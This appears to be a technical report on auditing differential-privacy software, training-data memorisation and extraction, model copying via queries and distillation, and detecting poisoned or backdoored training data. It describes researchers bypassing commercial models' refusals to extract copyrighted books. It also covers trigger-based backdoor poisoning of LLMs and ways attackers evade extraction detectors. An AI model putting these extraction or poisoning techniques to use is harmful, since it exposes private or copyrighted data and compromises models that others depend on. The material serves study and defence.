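An audit also has to allow for luck. A test with one true positive and no false positives would imply an infinite ε, and a couple more trials could reduce that to nothing. Tramèr and colleagues therefore calculated confidence bounds with less than a one in 10 billion chance of error. The true positive rate was almost certainly above 4,491 in 100,000, and the false positive rate below 274 in 100,000:

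ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) = ln 16.39 ≈ 2.797

The real ε was more than 13 times the claimed one. Without the safety margin, the raw counts would give an estimate of 3.34. A much smaller audit would have exposed the bug, since 1,000 models were enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. Training that many would take about eight hours on one graphics processor.

The audit showed that the software was faulty but not where the fault was. Tramèr and colleagues found it in the sensitivity calculation. In each layer, Backpropagation Clipping clips the layer's input to length C₁ and the error signal that returns to the layer during training to length C₂, rather than clipping the finished gradient. One record can then contribute at most C₁ × C₂ to the layer's gradient.

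Because the code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, it also divided the sensitivity by 4,096. But averaging shrank each error signal before the code clipped it, so a clipped signal could still be as long as C₂. With C₁ at 1 and C₂ at 0.01, the correct sensitivity was 0.01. The code used about 0.0000024, so it added noise that was 4,096 times too small.

A simple check would have caught this without any attack. If each of B records can contribute at most s, their total can't be longer than B × s. Here that limit was 4,096 × 0.0000024, or about 0.01, and the code produced longer gradients. The inventors accepted the finding and began to correct the noise. With the right amount of noise, the model was significantly less accurate, so at least part of the apparent advance came from the bug. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes.

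### Many canaries in one training run

Training 1,000 digit classifiers takes little compute, but training 1,000 large language models to look for a bug would be impractical. The method of Steinke and colleagues needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores each canary, based for instance on the model's loss, then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and can abstain on the rest.

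The definition of differential privacy limits how many guesses can be right. Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. Leaving δ aside, any particular model is at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it, so after training the odds are at most e^ε to 1. A guess is therefore right with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which gives the last column of the table above. Testers had attacked many canaries at once before, but they had no proof that they could count the guesses as separate evidence, since all of them came from the same model. Steinke and colleagues supplied the proof. It shows that the auditor can treat the guesses, in the worst case, like independent tosses of a biased coin.

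Suppose the claimed ε is 1.1, which allows up to 75% of guesses to be right on average. Out of 100 guesses, the auditor needs 83 right to reject the claim with 95% confidence. Out of 1,000, about 775 are enough, so using more canaries makes the audit more sensitive.

Even so, the audit can miss much of the leak. Steinke and colleagues tested it on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of at most 4. The canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%. The audit showed an ε of at least 1.8, even though the auditor could see the model's parameters at every step. If an audit always found 45% of the true ε, a bug that doubled the true ε from 4 to 8 would give a reading of 3.6, and the software would pass because 3.6 is below the claimed limit of 4.

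Annamalai and colleagues judge audits by whether they are efficient (need only a few runs), end-to-end (leave the software unmodified) and tight (measure an ε close to the true one). Early audits ran the software millions of times, which is practical for a noisy count but not for training. Auditing private training by comparing true and false positive rates still takes about 1,000 runs, or a few hundred if each run includes several canaries. One method gives tight results with two runs, but the auditor has to insert artificial gradients and observe every training step, so the audit could miss a bug in the code that computes the real gradients. As of early 2025, no audit of DP-SGD had all three properties.

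One-run audits also depend on the coin tosses. Without them, the non-members would not match the members, which is the problem Yang and colleagues try to correct for. A correct program could then fail its audit.

### Replaying a program on a neighbouring dataset

An audit based on outputs can only flag the program as a whole, so the developer still has to find the faulty line. Such audits also work poorly on programs that chain many private steps, and the problem is computationally intractable in general. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb et al., 2026) presents Re:cord-play, a tool that compares the program's internal values instead.

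A private program has a few functions that add noise to private values, surrounded by ordinary code. The ordinary code should depend only on public settings and on results that already contain noise. If a tester changes one record but keeps the noisy results the same, nothing in the ordinary code should change. Re:cord-play checks this in three steps:

1. **Record.** Run the program on dataset D. At each call to a noise function, store the function's name and settings, its private input, its noisy output and the state of the random number generator.
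2. **Replay.** Run the program on a neighbouring dataset D′. At each call, check that the function and settings match the recording. Store the new private input, but return the old output and restore the old random state.
3. **Compare.** At each call, measure the distance between the two private inputs. Report an error if it exceeds the sensitivity that the programmer declared.

Developers can also mark values that must be identical in both runs, such as the number of times a loop repeats.

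The function below is a simplified version of the example in Cebere and colleagues. It counts records, multiplies the count and adds noise.

```python
def private_count(records, factor, eps):
    total = factor * len(records)
    return add_noise(total, sensitivity=1, epsilon=eps)
```

Suppose the factor is 2 and the two datasets have three and four records. The first run stores a private input of 6 and the replay stores 8. The difference is 2 but the declared sensitivity is 1, so the tool reports a sensitivity error at this call. The programmer should have declared a sensitivity of 2.

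An ordinary audit could find the same bug. With ε set to 1, the noisy result is 8 or more half of the time for the larger dataset and 6.8% of the time for the smaller one. The ratio of these probabilities is about 7.4, or e², so the real ε is at least 2. But the auditor would need roughly 100 runs on each dataset to be confident that the real ε is above 1. The replay needs only one run on each, and it also identifies the call responsible.

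These steps assume that the noise functions work correctly. An extended version of the tool tests functions that nobody has vetted by running each one many times on its two stored inputs and estimating its privacy loss from the outputs. It then combines the estimates into a total for the program. This takes much less computation than rerunning the whole program for every sample.

### Bugs in 12 privacy libraries

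Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and report 13 privacy violations. Their table of results lists only 12 faults, in eight libraries. One of the faults, in SmartNoise SQL, makes the software overestimate how much of the privacy budget it has used, which doesn't weaken privacy. They stopped testing an implementation once they had found a bug, so the audit was not exhaustive.

| Kind of fault | Number listed | Example |
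|---|---|---|
| Wrong sensitivity | 4 | SmartNoise's covariance function limited outliers in a copy of the data, then used the original |
| Wrong amount of noise | 2 | MOSTLY AI's engine could run two steps that each spent the full ε, but counted only one |
| Ordinary code that depends on private data | 6 | The dpmm library took the range of possible values from the private records |

Many of the faults are ordinary programming mistakes. For linear regression, IBM's Diffprivlib should calculate one sensitivity by squaring whichever of a feature's two bounds has the larger absolute value, but the code used only the lower bound. For a feature that runs from 0 to 10, this gives a sensitivity of 0 instead of 100, so the code adds no noise. In Synthcity, the noise falls to zero if one setting equals the number of columns. A method called JAM, in the Private-PGM library, subtracts one error from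 another. Each error can shift by 2, in opposite directions, so the sensitivity should be 4, but the library has it wrong. The original research code had it right, and the mistake seems to have been introduced when the method moved to the new library.

Code that depends on private data can leak it even when the noise is added correctly. For example, Diffprivlib's logistic regression takes its list of classes from the training labels. If only one patient in a hospital's data has a certain rare disease, including that disease in the list reveals that the patient was in the data.

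The fault in Opacus, Meta's widely used library for private training, is less serious. Opacus calculates one of its settings from the number of records. This violates the privacy guarantee if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, because the dataset's size is then private. If they differ by replacing a record, the size can be public and there is no leak. The leak also shrinks as the dataset grows. Cebere had reported a similar problem in 2022, and the maintainers had not fixed it by the time of the audit.

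Cebere and colleagues also fed six of the libraries infinite values and NaN, a standard code for an undefined number. NaN is neither larger nor smaller than any number, so a rule such as "if x is above 10, set it to 10" leaves it unchanged. Only Google's library handled all these inputs correctly, though the researchers tested just its clustering function.

### Can a proof replace the audit?

An audit samples a program's behaviour, whereas formal verification could rule out whole classes of bugs. Researchers have applied verification to privacy code, mostly through special programming languages. Some of these languages track the sensitivity of every value, so the compiler can reject a program that adds too little noise. Such a language would catch the doubled count.

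The approach suits simple algorithms but works poorly for ones as complex as DP-SGD, according to Annamalai and colleagues. It also assumes that the basic noise functions are correct, but these can leak private information because of the way computers round numbers. Cebere and colleagues say that few practitioners use the languages because they are hard to learn and to combine with existing software. They recommend libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which offer a limited set of vetted operations and track sensitivity automatically. Moving an existing system to one of these can still mean rewriting much of it.

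AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They show that a program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. They cover inputs under 64 MB in a model of one type of processor and operating system.

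Proving these properties does not prove privacy. A program that adds 4,096 times too little noise can exit normally, so it could pass such a proof and still leak. To prove privacy, someone would first have to write a specification of what the program should guarantee. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, that specifications have become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proof work. For private training, the specification would have to define neighbouring datasets, what the attacker can see and how the computer generates noise. If it repeated the programmer's mistake about sensitivity, the proof could succeed despite the bug.

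A cheaper use of AI is to search for the bugs directly. Most privacy faults are logic bugs, in which a program runs normally but breaks a rule its authors meant it to follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A developer could try these methods on privacy code and use a replay to check any sensitivity fault the model suggests.

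Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove, without revealing the data, that it ran a particular algorithm. As Cebere and colleagues note, they don't show that the algorithm is private.

### What a passed audit leaves unproved

Differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, but an audit tests only a few. If the mislabelled digit had not stood out, the attack on Backpropagation Clipping would have missed the bug. A replay likewise checks only the code that runs on its two datasets. It can also miss rare random failures: a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs. Re:cord-play also relies on developers to mark the values that must not change, and it can't yet audit systems that run across many machines.

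An audit with a confidence level of 95% would wrongly reject a correct program at most 5% of the time. The confidence level doesn't measure how often the audit would miss a faulty program, which depends on the strength of the attack and the choice of canaries. Annamalai and colleagues therefore overstate what most of the audits they survey can establish when they write that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured at some level of confidence that it holds.

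Even bug-free software may protect people less than they expect. The guarantee often applies to a single record, so if a hospital stores each visit separately, the ε for a patient with ten visits could be ten times the stated one. The stated ε may also be too high to offer much protection. Software with an ε of 8 can pass every audit and still allow one record to make some outcomes almost 3,000 times as likely.

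## How much of a model or its data can be copied through queries?

In membership inference, the attacker already has the record and learns only whether the model trained on it. But some models also reproduce long passages of training data that the person querying them doesn't have, and an attacker who collects enough of a model's answers can sometimes build a working copy of the model.

### Measuring memorisation with planted records

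A model has memorised a piece of training data if its parameters contain that data in some form. Extraction means getting the model to output it. A model may have memorised text that no practical number of queries would extract, so developers need a way to measure memorisation directly.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model to predict the next character. When they typed the sentence up to the first few digits, the model completed the number. They had stopped training before the loss on new text began to rise, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the problem.

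Their measure of memorisation, exposure, uses canaries with a random part:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank)

Suppose a hospital adds a canary, the sentence "The patient code is 4821", to its training data, with the code chosen at random from 10,000 possibilities. After training, the hospital ranks all 10,000 versions of the sentence by the probability the model gives them. If the real code ranks fifth, its exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(5), or about 11. A code the model had never seen would rank fifth or higher only once in 2,000 cases. The maximum exposure is about 13.3 for a four-digit code and about 30 for a nine-digit one, so exposures are comparable only between canaries of the same format.

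Exposure can reveal a leak that ordinary use of the model would not. In one experiment, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among the billion possibilities. But the number began with 2, and the model's most likely first digit was 0, so a user who let the model finish the sentence would not have seen it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) ranks planted codes in fine-tuned language models for the same reason.

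To run the test, a developer inserts some canaries once and others tens or thousands of times, trains with the settings planned for the final model, and plots exposure against the number of copies. Carlini and colleagues did this for Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Very rare canaries had negligible exposure, and even one with 10,000 copies reached an exposure of only about 10. But a small translation model fully memorised a canary after four copies. Two training setups with almost the same accuracy could also memorise very different amounts, so a developer can use the test to choose the one that memorises less. Differentially private training prevented memorisation but reduced accuracy somewhat, while common remedies for overfitting did not prevent it.

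### Books inside open models

For real text, the standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token sequence from its training data and checks whether it outputs the other 50 exactly. Testers often check only the most likely continuation, which misses many extractable sequences. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that, for Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, this method extracted 7.24% of sequences, while a method that uses the probability of the exact continuation extracted 20.91%.

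That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gives every token a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. A high p for a long passage is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculated p at every tenth character of 200 books for 14 open models. It counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 tries. Most models had memorised little of most books, but a model with a low average can still have memorised much of a particular book. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages with a p of at least 1% covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book and 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*,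 a novel by an author who had sued Meta.

When the same procedure was run on books published after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations came near the threshold.

### Books from commercial models

Commercial services add refusals and output filters, and hide most of the probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such services in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their best results for the first Harry Potter book.

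| Model | Share of the book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter, so its low figure is weak evidence of how much it had memorised. The models can't be ranked because the settings differed between them. Most runs on the other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, and no model could continue it. All four models are now old, and these figures don't show how much their successors would reveal.

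### When does a match prove memorisation?

Short matches between a model's output and its training data can be coincidences. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for 10 tokens, but also about 1.84% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for new ones.

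*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. Cooper also objects that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the target text. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, and finds it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal far more. But without a test on books the models had never seen, it is unclear how much of the 85–90% is memorisation.

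Comparison with unseen text also shows that models memorise more than anyone can extract. For each book, Cooper and Swanberg's team set the threshold for memorisation at the score of the highest-scoring passage in a recent book by the same author. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker allowed 100,000 queries per passage could reliably recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. Some of the other memorised passages had probabilities near 10⁻²¹, so producing one at 1,000 queries a second would take several times the age of the universe.

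### Removing duplicates

Repetition in the training data is one of the main causes of memorisation. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that the rate at which models output a training sequence rises faster than the number of copies in the data, and that models very rarely reproduce text that occurs only once. According to *Merlin* (2026), an earlier study cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold by removing exact duplicates.

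Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't always help this much. Researchers trained the Pythia models both with and without duplicates, and the models trained without them memorised only slightly less. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that this may be because training made one and a half passes over the smaller dataset, which brought back some of the repetition.

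Models can also memorise text that is repeated with small changes. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten copies of a text and changed four tokens in each. The AUC of a membership test fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, although such changes can get the copies past a filter for repeated passages. Personal details can also leak through partial overlaps. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), a model memorised 177 email addresses that had no exact duplicates in the data. When the researchers removed other text containing the same names and retrained the model, it memorised only 10 of them.

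A developer can count exact and near-duplicates in the data before training a model. In one test on a collection of chatbot conversations, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that these counts were better than the loss at predicting which sequences a model would memorise (AUC of 0.96 versus 0.79).

### Model inversion

Model inversion recovers a typical member of a class instead of an actual record. The attacker picks a class y and searches for the input that the model most confidently assigns to it:

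maximise P(y | x; θ) over x

This resembles the search for adversarial examples, except that the attacker doesn't have to stay close to a starting image. The search needs a constraint that keeps the result natural, since a model may assign equally high confidence to meaningless noise.

The harm from inverting a model depends on what its classes are. Inverting a digit classifier produces a generic 3, which reveals nothing about anyone. In a face recognition system, each class is one person, so a typical member of the class is a likeness of that person, even if it matches no photograph in the training data. Tests for exact copies would miss this leak, so a developer has to run the inversion search on the model and check whether people can recognise the results.

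### Copying the model

A linear model is easy to copy exactly. The bank's model from the section on adversarial examples was

s = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 0.4

An attacker who doesn't know these numbers submits three applications:

| Income | Debt | Score returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.6 |

The first score is the model's constant term. Subtracting it from the other two scores gives the weights, 2 and −3. A linear model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries to copy, so a model with 20 inputs takes 21.

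Returning less information helps only a little. If the bank reports the chance of repayment as a whole percentage, the three answers are 60%, 92% and 7%. The attacker converts each back to a score with ln(p / (1 − p)) and gets weights of about 2.04 and −2.99. If the bank says only "approved" or "refused", the attacker can hold income at 0 and search for the debt at which the decision changes, then do the same with income at 1. Halving the range ten times locates each point to within 0.001. Two points determine the line between approval and refusal, so about 20 queries produce a copy that makes almost exactly the same decisions.

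An attacker can rarely copy a larger model with such a neat calculation. Instead, the attacker trains a surrogate on the queries and answers, and the surrogate usually only approximates the original. In one experiment, a surrogate trained on a text classifier's answers agreed with the classifier on 78% of film-review sentences.

Developers can test this on their own model. Hall's O'Reilly article recommends training several kinds of surrogate and recording how accurate each one is and what it reveals. The coefficients of a linear surrogate show the main trends. A decision tree may reveal how the model groups customers, or a rule an attacker could use to impersonate someone who gets favourable decisions. Hall gives no number of queries, so developers should try, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and measure agreement on new inputs each time. They should compare agreement with a baseline, because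 if the bank approves 92% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone already agrees with it 92% of the time. They should also repeat the test with public or invented inputs, because an outsider may not have realistic applications to submit.

Some attackers don't need to send queries. Hall points out that the news organisation ProPublica built a surrogate of COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, by matching its predictions with data from other sources.

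### Query monitoring and rate limits

A single extraction query usually looks ordinary, so monitoring systems look for patterns across many queries. In Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, the detector converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a window of 1,500 queries with a sample of past traffic:

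score = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both batches of queries come from the same kind of traffic, the score is close to zero. The operator sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of normal queries with each other, which requires no examples of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries and normal ones. The detector caught every window that contained only attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal windows. It caught 93.7% of windows when attack queries made up 10% of the window, and 59.0% when they made up 5%. The detector needed large windows. In a test on five of the pairings, cutting the window to 100 queries reduced detection at the 5% level from 74.4% to 1.2%.

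Older detectors did badly on text. PRADA, which was designed for image queries, flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of normal users in its original form, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of normal users.

An attacker who chose queries to resemble normal traffic lowered the new detector's success at the 5% level from 84% to 70% in one setting. This also reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 76% to 67%, but Liu and colleagues say that stronger attackers might do better. The sample of past traffic must also be free of attack queries. When 5% of it consisted of attack queries, the detector flagged 62.7% of normal windows and missed almost every window in which 5% of queries were attacks. The tests used public datasets, and a commercial chatbot's normal traffic is probably much more varied.

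Hall recommends rate limits, slower responses and stronger authentication, but reports no experiments. Liu and colleagues did not test rate limits either. Limits can make a large extraction slower and more expensive, but they can't protect a linear model that takes three queries to copy. A reasonable limit also would not have prevented the 52 requests that recovered most of a novel from Grok 3. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts.

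### Disputes over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model has its own parameters but picks up some of the original's abilities. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a genuine customer could easily reach in a few months. A per-account limit low enough to stop such a campaign would also affect many ordinary users.

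In September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. It describes companies that spread their requests over several providers, use resellers that hide who is asking, and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. Any single provider would see only part of this traffic.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. It also describes a harder-to-stop method, in which a company buys other people's conversations with a model. Query monitoring does little to stop this because the original users may have been ordinary customers. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale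 distillation.

The advisory calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, but the published figures are mostly counts of accounts and exchanges. They don't show how much worse the companies' models would have been without the copied outputs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures also don't establish how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation.

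## Can poisoned training records be found?

Unlike the query attacks in the last section, data poisoning leaves evidence in the training set. A developer who finds the poisoned records can remove them, retrain the model and perhaps learn who supplied them. How hard the records are to find depends on the attacker's goal.

Some attackers want to ruin a model for everybody. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked SpamBayes, a popular spam filter that learns from its users' mail. Their attack emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training on these emails as spam, the filter treated the words as signs of spam. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

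Other attackers target a particular input. A company might want to stop a rival's bid from reaching a customer, so it sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use. Nelson and colleagues tried this with 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000. Guessing 30% of the words in a target email was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

The third kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, like the one triggered by a sticker in *BadNets*. Most detection research concerns targeted poisoning and backdoors, because ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss both.

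### How few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents for large language models as for small ones. Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as poisoning a share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

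The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual amount of training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The switch needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

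Attackers could probably place 250 poisoned documents in training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the largest model.

The result is limited because the largest model was small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple behaviour that the researchers chose because they could measure it during training. They also did not show that a backdoor planted this early survives realistic safety training. In one of their tests, 100 corrective examples cut the German backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But those examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, so a developer would need some idea of which behaviour to correct.

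The finding is a problem for any detection tool that looks for unusual proportions, such as a suspicious group that makes up a tenth of the records. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model would have trained on about 155 million of them. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 155,000 clean documents. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned ones, reviewers would read about 620 clean documents for each poisoned one.

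Tools that look for unusual content might do better. The 250 poisoned documents each end in hundreds of random tokens, so a good filter for garbled text could remove them all. Souly and colleagues did not test such a filter, and an attacker with a different aim could write fluent text. They point out that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poison.

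The table lists the main tools in order of use. All of them need access to the training set.

| Tool | When | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks | Before training | Reliable records of where the data came from |
| Outlier removal | Before training | Ideally, a trusted sample of clean data |
| Reject on Negative Impact | During training | Trustworthy test records and many short training runs |
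| Spectral signatures | After training | The model's internal activity and an upper limit on the number of poisoned records |
| Activation clustering | After training | The model's internal activity |
| Influence functions | After a failure | The bad output and the model's parameters |
| Traceback | After a failure | The bad output and the means to train the model further |

### Provenance and outliers

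A provenance check traces where each record came from and who has changed it since. In the loan fraud described earlier, an edit log showing that one employee had changed 40 outcomes to "repaid" would have been enough to start an investigation. The check doesn't depend on how many records are bad or what they look like. But it reveals little about text from the open web, where the supplier may be anonymous.

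Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) note in *Poison Forensics* that an attacker can break into a server after the developer has checked the data but before training starts. The developer can detect any changes made in between by comparing a cryptographic hash of the data computed at the time of the check with one computed just before training. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.

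Outlier removal discards records that are far from the rest of their class. In the simplest version, the developer calculates the centre of each class and drops every record beyond a certain distance from it. If the poisoned records helped to set the centre, they may look normal. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) reports that one such method became much less effective without a trusted clean dataset. Outlier removal would also have missed the loan fraud, because the 40 records had ordinary values and only their labels were false.

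### Reject on Negative Impact

A more direct approach is to train with and without a record and see whether the record does harm. Nelson and colleagues called their version Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new email Q, they drew a training set T of 20 messages and a test set of 50, and calculated

impact(Q) = correct answers after training on T and Q − correct answers after training on T alone

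They repeated this five times with new samples and rejected Q if the average was strongly negative. The small training set helps because one bad message among 21 changes the filter visibly, while one among 10,000 might not.

The test used 120 ordinary spam emails and 15 repetitions of each of seven attacks on overall accuracy. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, and no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two values caught all the attack emails with no false alarms.

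RONI failed completely against targeted attacks, because an email designed to block one future bid does no measurable harm to how the filter classifies the test messages. RONI also misses backdoors, because the developer has no test records with the trigger. The test records also need correct labels. In the loan fraud, accuracy measured against the altered file rose, so a bank that drew its test records from that file could have kept the false records.

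These results are from 2008, and the method suits models that take a fraction of a second to train. Nobody could repeat it for each of 155 million documents on a large language model. Even if they could, the effect of one document out of 250 would probably be too small to see.

### Looking at how the model represents its data

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before producing an answer. A backdoored network has learned to rely heavily on the trigger, so inputs with the trigger tend to have similar representations. Two methods from 2018 use this similarity to find poisoned records after a first round of training.

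Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the representations of a class vary most. If R(xᵢ) is the representation of record i, R̄ is the class average and v is that direction, the record's score is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose a class has eight clean images with representations close to (0, 0) and two poisoned ones at (10, 0). The average is about (2, 0), and the images vary most along the first axis. Along this axis, each clean image is about 2 from the average and scores about 4, while each poisoned image is about 8 away and scores about 64. The developer then removes the highest-scoring images and retrains. Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times as many records as the attacker could have poisoned, so here they would remove three images, one of them clean.

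The method was tested on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark. It removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main tests. In the worst test, it missed 57 of 250, but after retraining the mark caused the intended mistake only 2% of the time, down from 74%. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time.

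The method is better for cleaning data than for accusing anyone of poisoning it, because it removes the same number of images from every class. If an attacker has poisoned one class with 250 images, the method discards 3,750 images in total, and at least 3,500 of them are clean.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the method is sure to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and σ a limit on how widely each group spreads in any direction. The method can separate the groups if

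(distance between the two group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the records are poisoned, and about 1,900σ apart when 0.00016% are. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might work with a smaller gap, but the guarantee is of little use for a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge collection.

Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs no estimate of how many records are poisoned. It works as follows:

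1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the activity of its last hidden layer for every training record.
2. For each class, compress these activations to about ten numbers per record.
3. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each record to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

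The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. The clusters' relative size is a quick clue to whether one is poisoned. In the tests, clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison typically split 85 to 15. A more reliable check is to retrain without the suspect cluster and then classify that cluster with the new model. If the new model mostly disagrees with the cluster's labels, the labels are probably false. In six of the handwritten digit classes, the new model gave 90 to 98% of the removed poisoned images their true label.

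Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the digits in each class, and the clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the method depends heavily on what the network has learned. The method also found every poisoned film review in a set where 10% of the reviews labeled negative were positive ones signed "travelerthehorse".

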